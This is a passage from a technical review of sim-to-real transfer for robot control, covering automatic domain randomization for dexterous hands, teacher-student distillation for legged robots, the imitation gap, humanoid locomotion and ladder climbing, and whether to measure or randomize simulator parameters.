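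The critics had the better case about the sensors. The announcement listed the sensor-equipped cube among its prototypes but didn't say that the 60% and 20% rates depended on it. Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, replied that results without sensors existed but were weaker, and that the vision system was the limit. Marcus then wrote that the success rate without sensors was zero for a fully scrambled cube, and Zaremba denied this. Marcus was right about the full scramble. In the paper's results, the camera-only system completed the half scramble in two of ten trials and the full scramble in none.

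Irpan considered the solver irrelevant, since using one makes the handling no easier. His objection, which bears directly on ADR, was that much of the success came from careful work on the simulator. In the real hand, a tendon couples the two outer joints of each finger, so how far each joint bends depends on the position of both. The 2018 simulator modeled this coupling incorrectly. For the cube, the team added tendons and pulleys to the simulated fingers and recalibrated them. On a simplified cube with only two moving faces, policies trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 turns on the real hand over ten trials, while those trained in the new one averaged 14.3 over another ten. Irpan concluded that randomization still requires a well-designed simulator. It replaces some of the engineers' time with computing time, but only where the simulator already includes roughly the right effects.

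### Does the policy learn while it runs?

Akkaya and colleagues also claim that ADR produces a policy that learns during deployment. The network's weights don't change after training, so any such learning must take place in the LSTM's memory. They use "learning" narrowly, to mean working out the physics of the particular hand and cube the policy is controlling. This is the adaptive behaviour that a latent MDP rewards. They hypothesize that when the simulated worlds are varied enough, a network of limited size can't memorize a solution for each and has to acquire a general way of identifying them.

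To test for adaptation, they ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube repeatedly. Once flip times levelled off, the average flip took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first. The policy was also most likely to drop the cube early in a trial. They counted times only from trials that reached 50 flips. Trials in difficult worlds tended to end sooner, so including them would have raised the average time for early flips but not for later ones, and even a policy that never adapted would have seemed to speed up.

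The speed-up alone is weak evidence, because the cube starts in a random position and the hand may just need time to get a good grip. So the team interfered after the 10th and 30th flips, in three different ways:

- **Erasing the memory.** The physics and the grip stayed the same, but the next flip took longer, and then the times came down again.
- **Changing the physics.** The memory stayed intact but now described the wrong world. Flips slowed down and failures rose, more than after an erased memory, and then the policy recovered.
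- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then declined gradually. The policy never quite caught up with trials in which the joint had been broken from the start, and those never matched trials with a healthy hand.

Erasing the memory is the most informative of these tests because nothing outside the network changes, so the slowdown shows that the policy was using something it had stored. Some of this may have been short-lived information, such as the cube's speed, which the policy doesn't observe directly and has to infer from recent positions. The slowdown after a change in physics suggests that the memory also holds information about the particular world.

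A second set of tests examined what the policy's memory stored. The Dactyl team had done this for the size of the block, but these tests tracked several parameters over time. A small network was trained to predict from the memory whether a parameter was above or below average. At the start of an episode, it did no better than chance. As the hand handled the cube, the network's accuracy rose to more than 80% for the cube's size but reached only 50–60% for its mass. The block policy stored more about mass than the cube policy did, possibly because it tosses the block around, while the cube policy moves more deliberately.

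The stored information is coarse. In another version, the reading network predicted which of eight equal intervals contained the cube's size. Its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, which is like narrowing eight equally likely intervals down to four. Most of the drop happened within five seconds, about the time of the first flip, and then the uncertainty stopped falling. Akkaya and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy keeps only the information it needs.

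They also found that policies trained with more randomization stored more information. After 4.8 seconds, the reading network classified the block's size correctly 68% of the time for the small ADR policy, 75% for the medium, 79% for the large and 83% for XL. This fits the hypothesis, but the policies with more randomization had also trained for longer. Also, unless all four policies encountered the same range of sizes, the wider ranges would have made classification easier, since a block far from average size is easier to classify.

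All these measurements come from simulation. On the real hand, the team only noticed that drops seemed more common early in a trial and after the policy had been stuck on one turn for a while, perhaps because it no longer retained information about how the cube moves. The tests also don't show the policy learning anything outside the kinds of variation it was trained on. The test with a broken joint comes closest, but the policy recovered only partly.

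### DeXtreme: a cheaper hand and a second test

OpenAI later gave up robotics, as Oitzman reported in *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (2021). NVIDIA's *DeXtreme* (2022) was the next major test of ADR on a real hand. It used the four-fingered Allegro Hand, which costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow Hand, and tracked the cube with three ordinary cameras and no markers. Eight graphics processors, each simulating 16,384 hands at once, trained the best policies in two and a half days.

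Their version of ADR keeps 40% of the simulated hands at the edges of the ranges. It widens a range when the hands at its edge average more than 20 successes, and narrows it when they average fewer than 5. It starts from modest ranges instead of single values. Some ranges grew a great deal. The cube's friction initially varied from 0.3 to 0.9 times the default, and by the end from 0.01 to 1.60 times. The maximum probability of a late reading of the cube's position rose from 5% to 47%. Other ranges, such as the hand's mass, stayed fixed because the simulator couldn't change them during a run.

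The team tested one ADR policy and one with hand-tuned ranges, with ten trials on each of three days:

| Ranges | Mean by day | Median by day | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 27.8, 26.6, 20.8 | 14, 20.5, 12 | 112 |
| Manual | 14.8, 11.9, 10.0 | 14.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 35 |

Over all 30 trials, the mean was 25.1 with ADR and 12.2 without. The medians were closer, at 17 and 10, because a few very long runs raised ADR's mean. The cube often got stuck in one position under the policy trained with manual ranges, while the ADR policy could usually free a stuck cube. This comparison is fairer to manual tuning than OpenAI's, which used outdated manual ranges, but less fair on training time, since the ADR policy trained for 60 hours and the manual one for 34.

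*DeXtreme* also identifies a weakness in ADR, which evaluates each edge separately and ignores how parameters interact. Suppose the policy can handle either very slippery cubes or long delays, but not both. If the friction range widens first, slippery cubes will turn up in the episodes that test long delays, and the delay range may never grow. The reverse can also happen, so the final ranges depend partly on luck. To reduce the problem, the team ran ADR separately on each of the eight processors, so that each could arrive at a different set of ranges.

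### DORAEMON: widening everything at once

ADR also spends a large share of its experience at the edges of the ranges, which biases training towards extreme conditions. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed an alternative called DORAEMON that needs no edge tests. The engineer defines what counts as a successful episode and chooses a success rate $\alpha$ that the policy must maintain. The algorithm then looks for the most varied distribution of simulators that still satisfies this condition:

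$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal H(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{success}\mid\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha.$$

Here $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution of the simulator's parameters, $\mathcal H$ is its entropy and $\theta$ denotes the policy's weights. In practice, the program alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the distribution, and it limits how far the distribution can move in one step.

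Before each move, the program predicts how well the policy would do under a new distribution by reweighting the episodes from training. Suppose the policy succeeded in 72 of 80 episodes with normal friction and 8 of 20 with high friction, or 80% overall. If the new distribution drew high friction 40% of the time, each success at high friction would count double and each at normal friction would count three quarters. The predicted success rate would be $(72\times0.75+8\times2)/100=70\%$. If $\alpha$ is 70%, the program can raise the share of high friction to 40% but no higher. These predictions can be too optimistic. If the actual success rate falls below $\alpha$, the program moves to the nearby distribution with the highest predicted success, even if that means less variety.

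Because the condition applies to the whole distribution, DORAEMON accounts for combinations of parameters that ADR's separate edge tests can miss. It still draws each parameter independently, so it can't include both slippery cubes and long delays without also including the combination. A lower $\alpha$ can give a better policy overall because the policy meets a wider variety of conditions in training, even though it fails more often there. Tiboni and colleagues report that DORAEMON needed less simulated experience than ADR and solved standard simulated tasks over a wider range of physics than other methods. They also transferred a policy to a real seven-joint arm, which pushed a box of unknown weight and balance.

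### A robot hand in 2026

Newer hands and faster simulators haven't made transfer reliable. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (Casas, Teal and colleagues, 2026) describes each movement as a change in the shape of an imaginary ball held by the fingers, to let one policy control several different hands. In simulation, a policy trained only on the LEAP Hand, a low-cost, four-fingered design, averaged 9.8 consecutive cube reorientations out of a maximum of 10. On the real hand, the same kind of policy averaged 2.0 over ten trials, with a best run of 6. A conventional policy that controlled the joints directly fell from 9.3 in simulation to 0.6 on the real hand.

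The team had calibrated the simulator with measurements of the real hardware and randomized the physics. They report that performance depends heavily on the settings of the low-level motor controllers. Their scores are far below the 25.1 that *DeXtreme* averaged with ADR four years earlier, but the hands, cubes and time limits all differ, so the gap is weak evidence about the training methods. In their own tests, a policy trained on four kinds of hand averaged 1.1 on the real LEAP Hand, worse than one trained on that hand alone. Casas and colleagues suggest that it had learned only cautious movements that suit every hand, which is the drawback of robust behaviour when the policy doesn't adapt.

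## How do legged robots adapt to ground they cannot measure?

A walking robot may cross concrete, wet grass and gravel within a minute. How hard it can push off without slipping depends on the friction under each foot. How high it must lift a foot depends on the shape of the ground, and the torque that keeps it upright depends on its load and the strength of its motors. Its most dependable sensors are the encoders that measure joint angles and the inertial unit that measures how the body tilts and turns, but they don't directly measure friction, ground shape, load or motor strength. Roboticists call this kind of sensing *proprioception*, and they call a robot that has no other sensors "blind". Cameras and laser scanners can measure the shape of the ground, but not how slippery it is or whether it will give way.

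The hidden quantities leave traces in the joint readings. A slipping foot travels further than it should, and a foot that hits a step stops early. A policy with memory could in principle infer the ground from these traces, but learning to do so by trial and error is hard. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated four-legged robot the last 0.4 seconds of its own readings and trained it directly with reinforcement learning. It never learned to keep its balance, which they attribute to a sparse reward signal. The network has to learn to walk and to interpret its readings at the same time, and neither skill brings much reward without the other.

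### A teacher with access to the simulator

Lee and colleagues solved this with *teacher-student distillation*, which trains two policies. The teacher learns to walk by reinforcement learning, using *privileged information*, meaning facts that the simulator can supply but the real robot cannot sense. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour from only what the real robot can sense.

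The teacher's ordinary inputs, $o_t$, include the commanded direction, the motion of the body, and the joint angles and speeds. Its privileged inputs, $x_t$, include the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, which feet are touching the ground and how hard, the friction, and any outside push. One network compresses $x_t$ into a short vector $\bar l_t$. Another turns $\bar l_t$ and $o_t$ into an action $\bar a_t$, which sets each leg's stepping rate and adjusts the foot positions given by a built-in stepping motion.

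In place of $x_t$ the student gets $H$, a record of the past two seconds of proprioception, made up of 100 snapshots with 60 numbers each. From $H$ it computes its own vector $l_t$, and then an action $a_t$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\lVert\bar a_t(o_t,x_t)-a_t(o_t,H)\rVert^2+\lVert\bar l_t(o_t,x_t)-l_t(H)\rVert^2 .$$

Training penalizes the student when its action or its description of the ground differs from the teacher's. This is much easier than reinforcement learning because the teacher supplies a correct answer at every time step.

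During this stage the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the right answer for each situation the student gets into. If the teacher controlled the robot, the data would contain only competent steps, and the student would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. This procedure is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

The simulator varied friction, sensor noise and outside pushes, but it varied the terrain most elaborately, with hills, steps and stairs of adjustable size. For each setting, the program measured *traversability*, the share of time steps in which the robot moved in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 m/s. It then favoured settings with a traversability between 0.5 and 0.9. If the robot scores 0.97 on 5 cm stairs, 0.7 on 12 cm stairs and 0.1 on 25 cm stairs, the program keeps the 12 cm stairs and drops the others. It also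 makes small random changes to the settings it keeps, so the stairs grow as the robot improves. Teachers trained on terrain drawn uniformly at random did worse because they often failed too early to learn much.

### From rigid ground to mud and snow

The quadruped robot ANYmal walked through mud, moss, snow, rubble and running water, although its controller had been trained in a simulator where every surface was rigid. It averaged 0.45 m/s on moss and 0.34 m/s in mud, while the earlier hand-designed controller averaged about 0.20 m/s on both, excluding its falls. In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, two robots used the learned controller in four one-hour missions without a failure. ANYmal also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, nearly a quarter of its weight, although the simulator had never included a load.

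The transfer to mud probably worked because a blind robot doesn't need to recognize mud. In the joint readings, a sinking foot resembles a foot landing on ground that is lower than expected, which was common in the simulator.

In simulated tests, shortening the policy's memory hardly mattered on smooth slopes but mattered a great deal on a step, especially when the hind legs arrived, because a policy with a long memory could lift them higher after the front legs had met the obstacle. On the real robot, the left front foot rises at most 12.9 cm in normal walking on flat ground. After catching on a 16.8 cm step, it rose by up to 22.5 cm on later attempts, though nobody had programmed this reflex. Lee and colleagues also trained a separate network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal numbers, and the reconstructed ground in front of the robot rose when a foot hit the step.

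### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a separate part of the controller to estimate hidden conditions. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, ran on the Unitree A1, a relatively cheap 12 kg quadruped.

The hidden conditions form a list $e_t$ of 17 numbers: the size and position of the load (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the local height of the ground. A network $\mu$ compresses them into eight numbers, $z_t$, which Kumar and colleagues call the *extrinsics*. The walking policy $\pi$ receives these along with the robot's present state $x_t$ and its previous action:

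$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,a_{t-1},z_t).$$

In phase one, reinforcement learning trains $\mu$ and $\pi$ together. The reward favours forward motion and penalizes wasted energy, hard landings and jerky movement. On the real robot $e_t$ is unknown, so phase two trains an adaptation module $\phi$ to estimate $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1}),\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert\hat z_t-z_t\rVert^2 .$$

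The simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates throughout this phase, even when they are still nearly random, for the same reason that Lee and colleagues let the student walk. The first phase took 24 hours and the second took 3 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics processor.

On the robot, $\pi$ produces joint targets 100 times a second, while $\phi$ updates its estimate only about 10 times a second. $\phi$ can run more slowly because the conditions usually change more slowly than the legs move, and this suits a small onboard computer. A single network that took the whole history as input could run only 10 times a second, and it walked badly even in simulation.

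In training, friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5, the load from 0 to 6 kg, and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. The program had a 0.4% chance of redrawing these conditions at each step, or once every 2.5 seconds on average, so the policy had to keep revising its estimate of them.

Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with slightly wider ranges and more frequent changes than in training:

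| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Policy given the true extrinsics | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| One robust policy with no estimate | 62.4% |
| Estimating the physical quantities themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation with the module off | 52.1% |
| Tuning the extrinsics from trial runs | 41.7% |

Estimating eight compressed numbers worked better than estimating the physical quantities. Weak motors and a heavy load, for example, can both make the legs lag, and half a second of readings may not be enough to tell them apart. If both require the same correction, the policy doesn't need to identify the cause.

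The real A1 crossed a foam mattress and an uneven foam surface in every trial and stepped down 15 cm in 80% of trials. It carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. With the adaptation module off, the robot stopped moving forward under loads above 8 kg, though it rarely fell. With plastic wrapped around its feet, it crossed an oily sheet in 90% of runs. In the plotted run, two of the eight estimated numbers shifted when the feet began to slip, and stayed shifted while the robot regained its rhythm with higher torque at the knee.

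These tests show that the policy relies on its estimates. They are weaker evidence that adapting works better than being robust, because a policy trained to use an estimate will do worse without one. In simulation, the policy without its estimate did worse than the robust policy, which was trained without one. The team didn't run the robust policy on the real robot because it might have damaged the robot, so the most important comparison, 73.5% for the adaptive policy against 62.4% for the robust one, comes from simulation.

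### Vision that is sometimes wrong

A blind robot has to touch an obstacle before it can respond, which makes it slow. Lee and colleagues note that their robot will walk off a cliff if told to. A camera or laser scanner introduces other errors. Tall grass looks like solid ground, and a shiny floor can look like a trench. When the feet slip, the robot misjudges its own position and maps the terrain in the wrong place.

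Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, trained ANYmal to use such a map without depending on it. Their teacher received exact ground heights, while their student received heights corrupted in one of three ways, chosen at the start of each episode. In 60% of episodes the noise was ordinary. In 30% the heights around each foot had large offsets, as they would with a drifting map or deep snow. In 10% the noise was so strong that the map was useless.

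The student combines its senses through a gate. A recurrent network first merges proprioception, the features $l^e_t$ extracted from the map, and its own memory into a provisional summary $b'_t$. The final summary is

$$b_t=g_b(b'_t)+\alpha_t\odot l^e_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\sigma(g_a(b'_t)),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are small networks, $\sigma$ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Where $\alpha_t$ is near 0, the map features hardly count. Training penalizes the student for differing from the teacher's action and for failing to reconstruct the true ground from $b_t$. If the map shows flat ground but the feet keep hitting something, the student can reduce both penalties by trusting the feet.

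The researchers tested this with objects made to mislead the sensors. When the robot stepped onto a soft foam block that looked solid, its estimate of the ground height dropped on contact and stayed down after the foot had left. With a block of clear plastic, the estimate rose on contact. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, then adjusted its steps and climbed.

With working vision, the robot reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm and walked at 1.2 m/s, whereas the blind controller began to fail at 20 cm and walked at 0.6 m/s. The robot with vision also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling. The hike took 78 minutes, two minutes more than a hiking guide suggests for people.

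When an edge hides a drop from the robot's sensors, Miki and colleagues' policy still acts as if the surface continues, so the robot may step off. They suggest that a future version could probe doubtful ground with a foot. The current policy doesn't, and its training did little to encourage probing.

### What a student cannot learn by copying

Suppose a robot is walking towards a hole with a path on either side. One path is icy, each with equal probability, and the robot's sensors can't detect the ice. The teacher gets the friction from the simulator and always steers to the safe side. Write $-1$ for steering left and $+1$ for steering right. The student has the same observations in both cases, so it must choose the same action $a$ in both, and its average squared error is

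$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+1)^2=a^2+1 .$$

The error is smallest at $a=0$, the average of the two safe actions, which takes the robot straight into the hole. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities instead of its average does a little better, but it goes left or right with equal probability and so ends up on the ice in half its attempts.

The error can't fall below 1, however long training lasts. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, call this an *irreducible imitation gap*. It appears whenever the teacher acts differently in two situations that give the student identical observations.

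A robot that can't tell whether a path is safe should test it with one foot. The teacher never does this, because its privileged information already identifies the safe path. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes the general point that an expert with privileged information never demonstrates exploration, so an imitator never learns to explore. DAgger doesn't help, because the teacher recommends the safe path wherever the student goes and never recommends a test.

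*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives an example in which the student wastes time instead of getting hurt. The student starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end, but the student sees only nearby cells, so it learns to step left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one cell ahead, it takes an average of 91 steps to reach the goal this way. Walking in one direction until an end is visible, then turning back if the goal isn't there, takes an average of 19.

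Small errors in copying can also accumulate. If $\varepsilon$ bounds the mismatch between teacher and student, and no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, a bound that Mammadov and colleagues cite is

$$V_{\text{teacher}}-V_{\text{student}}\le\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted return. With $\gamma=0.99$, the right-hand side is about $28{,}000\,R_{\max}\sqrt\varepsilon$. The two returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing unless $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00005. Actual losses may be far smaller, but a student that copies well at each step has no guarantee of walking well.

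A student can imitate its teacher exactly if its observations contain everything about the hidden conditions that affects the teacher's action. Ordinary walking nearly meets this requirement, which is why copying worked for Lee and Kumar and their colleagues. Each step presses a foot against the ground, so friction and load soon show up in the joint readings without a deliberate test. Copying runs into trouble when normal steps reveal a condition too late, such as a drop beyond an edge.

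### Reinforcement learning for the student

One remedy is to keep training the student, or the policy that uses its estimates, with reward. The method of Kumar and colleagues trains the walking policy on exact extrinsics, but the policy then has to work with estimates. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a third phase that retrains the policy by reinforcement learning on the imperfect estimates, so it can learn to be careful where they tend to be wrong. After this training, Cassie, a life-sized two-legged robot, walked on foam and slippery ground and towed a load.

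Another version combines copying and reward from the start. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Digit, a 1.6 m humanoid, by minimizing

$$L(\pi_o)=L_{\mathrm{RL}}(\pi_o)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_o\,\Vert\,\pi_s).$$

Here $\pi_o$ is the student, $\pi_s$ is the teacher, $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks to zero by about the middle of training, so the student copies the teacher early on, when it would learn little from rewards alone, and can later depart from the teacher's behaviour. In tests on slopes, this combination outperformed copying alone and reinforcement learning alone.

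The student is a *transformer*, the kind of network behind large language models. It takes the last 16 pairs of observations and actions, covering about a third of a second, and weighs each pair by its relevance to the next action. It has no separate adaptation module, and its weights stay fixed while the robot walks, so any adaptation comes from this short context. The simulator varied the robot's dynamics, control settings, delays, sensor noise and the ground, which was flat, rough or gently sloping.

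The Digit robot had no camera, but the team observed no falls during a week of full-day outdoor tests on pavements, grass and running tracks. The robot took shorter steps on downward slopes and returned to its normal gait on flat ground. The training terrain never included steps, but when a foot caught on one, the robot lifted its legs higher and faster on the next attempts. In a detailed simulator supplied by Digit's maker, the policy did better than the maker's controller on steps and loose planks, and both did well on slopes.

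Mammadov and colleagues object that further reinforcement learning brings back the training burden that distillation was meant to avoid. They also find that the teacher's guidance can badly hinder a student whose best behaviour is very different from the teacher's.

### Changing the teacher

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the teacher and student together and subtracts from the teacher's reward an estimate of how far the student's actions differ from the teacher's. A teacher that goes left or right depending on ice the student cannot see now loses reward, and may do better by taking a route that is safe wherever the ice is. Mammadov and colleagues point out that the penalty changes the task and that its weight needs careful tuning for each environment.

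The RAIL method keeps the reward unchanged and restricts the teacher's information. In one test task, set on a grid, the teacher observes all the neighbouring cells and the student observes only the three in front of it. An ordinary teacher moves sideways without turning, but the student has to turn to see where it is going. RAIL trains two encoders, one for each agent's observations, to produce matching vectors for the same moment and different vectors for different moments. Information that only the teacher has can't be matched, so the encoders tend to discard it. A single policy learns from the teacher's vectors and then runs on the student's. The encoders are never trained on the reward, because that would push the teacher's private information back into the vectors.

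RAIL beat strong alternatives in simulation. For walking, the student's observation would have to include some history, because RAIL's encoders take only the present observation and friction becomes apparent only over several steps.

Another option is to drop the teacher and give privileged information only to the critic, as with the pushing arm and Dactyl. A policy trained this way has no imitation gap because it doesn't copy a teacher, but it learns slowly. Radosavovic and colleagues found that direct training took too much time and computation for Digit, and Lee and colleagues found that it failed outright.

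### Humanoids in 2025 and 2026

By this time, developers could train a walking policy quickly. In 2022 work cited by He and Xu, thousands of simulated ANYmals learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. Developers moved on to humanoids and harder movements.

The robot maker Figure described its walking controller in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It varied the physical properties of thousands of simulated robots, along with the terrain and the behaviour of the motors, and exposed the robots to trips, slips and shoves. The policy is proprioceptive, and a faster control loop on the robot corrects the torque at each joint about a thousand times a second. Ten Figure 02 robots walked with the same network and no individual tuning, which suggests that the policy tolerates differences between machines. Figure gives no fall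 rate or success rate.

In *motion tracking*, a humanoid reproduces a recorded human movement. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) takes the movements from AI-generated videos, which often distort the body. Its teacher policy receives the full simulator state, and its student policy receives past proprioception and the target positions of points on the body. Training used 8,123 recorded human motions, varied the friction, mass, motor strength, controller gains and delay, and included occasional shoves. The policy outperformed strong baselines in simulation, and a real Unitree G1 humanoid reproduced movements stably without further training.

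The clearest measurements come from ladder climbing. *LadderMan* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained separate teacher policies for ladders with different slopes and rung spacings, all from one recorded climb. The teachers received the ladder's exact position, while the student policy had a depth camera, proprioception and a command to go up or down. During the teachers' training, link masses varied by ±10%, static friction ranged from 0.3 to 7.2, and each ladder's slope varied by one degree and its rung spacing by one centimetre.

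The student learned by copying and reinforcement learning together, with the same kind of loss as Digit's. Two further measures dealt with vision. On the real robot, a pretrained network computed cleaner depth images from the stereo camera. In training, the program sometimes erased everything in the image except the rungs, so that the policy wouldn't depend on rails and supports. The team then removed each component in turn and ran ten real trials per ladder:

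| Version | Ladder A | Ladder B | Ladder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Copying only, no reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No pretrained depth network | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| No erasing around the rungs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot trained only to copy its teachers failed in 28 of 30 trials. This may be partly because the teachers knew the ladder exactly, but Zhao and colleagues also point to accumulating errors and to ladders that fall between the teachers' specialities. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

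The real ladders were also much alike. The recorded climb was on ladder A, and the other two were within four degrees of its slope and two centimetres of its spacing, though their rungs had different dimensions. Evidence for a wider range comes from simulation, where success exceeded 95% in the middle of the tested range and averaged about 57% near its edges. The system still cannot climb vertical ladders. *Robust Ladder Climbing with a Quadrupedal Robot* (Vogel, Baines and colleagues, 2024) reports that a quadruped has done so, with 90% success on slopes from 70 to 90 degrees. That robot had special hooked feet, and according to Zhao and colleagues it relied on motion capture and a known ladder shape.

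Soccer adds an opponent. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a miniature humanoid learned to play one against one, get up quickly after a fall and block shots. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) describes soccer training for the larger G1. Skild AI's general robot model, S1, first practised dribbling and kicking with human movements as a reference. It then played more than 140 simulated years of matches against recent versions of itself, with the objective of scoring goals. It sets the angle of every joint 50 times a second. Skild reports that the policy can play against people and other robots in the real world. As of September 2026, the company had not published its training and transfer methods in detail, so outsiders couldn't tell what it had randomized or how much the randomization had helped.

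## How wide should the randomization be, and when is measuring better?

If the randomization ranges are too narrow, the policy may face conditions on the real robot that it never trained on. If they are too wide, the policy has to handle simulated robots unlike any real one, which can make it cautious or mediocre, or stop it from learning at all. Automatic domain randomization sets the ranges by what the policy can handle, so they may still be too narrow or too wide for the real robot. Engineers can also measure the robot and randomize less.

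### What excess width costs

*Closing the Sim-to-RealLoop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated arm to open a drawer while varying only the cabinet's sideways position. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, the arm learned the task. With 10 cm, it reached the handle but didn't open the drawer. When the position varied along all three axes, the arm learned the task only with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and otherwise didn't reach the handle. The arm's inputs included the handle's position, so it had the information it needed at every width, but at the larger widths it didn't learn to use that information within the 200 rounds of training.

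Wide ranges can also include impossible tasks. In a second task, the arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. Randomizing the peg and hole sizes and the rope's properties produced many cases where the peg was too big or the rope too short. No policy can succeed in these cases, so they waste training time. Extreme settings can also break the simulated physics.

Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, found a similar problem on a real motorized cart that swings a hanging pole upright. Their first controller, trained without randomization, switched the motor so violently that it broke a plastic wheel within about two seconds. They then smoothed the motor commands and trained several more controllers. Only one worked on the real cart, and it was trained with three motor constants varied by up to 5%. Controllers trained with no variation,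 with four parameters varied by 10%, or with every parameter varied by 10% all failed. The controllers also differed in how gradually the ranges grew during training, and Xu and Tran describe their evidence as coming from a limited set of experiments.

They had chosen parameters with a low to moderate effect on the motion to stay close to a model they trusted. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* recommends nearly the opposite, modeling or randomizing only the parameters that most affect transfer. The two approaches can be reconciled by considering how well the engineers know each parameter. The length of a pole matters a great deal, but engineers can measure it with a ruler. A delay in the control loop may matter just as much and be harder to determine, so it is a better candidate for randomization.

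### An experiment with a measurement budget

In June 2026, Rizvi and Tomar directly compared measuring with randomizing. The task was to control a pendulum whose mass and rod length were unknown to the learner. A second simulator, in which the pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, stood in for the real machine. The training simulator started from a guess of 1.0 for both.

To measure the "real" pendulum, they applied random torques in several runs, recorded its angular speed with added noise, and searched for the mass and length that best predicted each next reading. They then trained a policy on masses and lengths drawn from a band around that estimate. Combining five measurement budgets, five band widths and ten random seeds gave 250 training runs. The return is the negative of a penalty, so numbers closer to zero are better.

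| Measurement runs | Values used in training | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The initial guess | −771 |
| 0 | Within 50% of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | Anything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | The estimate | about −420 |
| 10 | The estimate | −344 |
| 50 | The estimate | −337 |
| 50 | Within 50% of the estimate | about −516 |

Ten measurement runs raised the return by 427, and forty more added almost nothing. Once any data existed, widening the band never improved the return. A 20% band lowered it by 18 to 35 points, and a 50% band lowered it by 165 to 198.

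The band around the initial guess never included the true mass, so its poor result isn't surprising. But the range from 0.3 to 3.0 did include the true values, and training on it was statistically no better than training on the wrong guess. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that one policy trained for the whole range is mediocre on any particular pendulum. They also note that 75,000 training steps may have been too few for the widest bands. They describe a standard learning algorithm and don't mention giving the policy memory. A policy with memory might recognize a heavy pendulum from its first swing and lose less performance when trained on a wide range, but the experiment doesn't test this.

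After 50 runs, the estimated mass and length were still 0.64 away from the truth on average, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. But training on the estimate alone gave the highest return, so this task evidently tolerates a good deal of error.

Without data, a wide band did help when the real pendulum was further from the initial guess, with a mass of 2.5 and a length of 2.0. Halving the sensor noise reduced the number of runs needed to get most of the benefit to about five, and doubling it raised the number to nearly fifty.

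The set-up favoured measurement because both simulators used the same equations, so some choice of mass and length would reproduce "reality" exactly. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable when the simulator leaves out part of the physics. The set-up also favoured measurement because the "real" pendulum never changed. A walking robot moves from one surface to another, so measuring one floor isn't enough.

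### Ranges fitted to real behaviour

Several methods use real data to choose the ranges themselves. Chebotar and colleagues called theirs SimOpt. It starts from a modest range and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current distribution of simulators.
2. Run the policy on the real robot a few times and record what happens.
3. Run the same policy in thousands of simulators with different parameters.
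4. Shift the distribution towards the parameters whose recordings best match the real ones.

If $\phi_i$ describes the distribution in round $i$, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}}\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\left[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\mathrm{real}})\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\phi_{i+1}}\Vert p_{\phi_i}\right)\le\epsilon,$$

where $D$ adds up the differences between a simulated and a real recording. The constraint limits how far the distribution can move in one round, because the policy has trained only on the old one.

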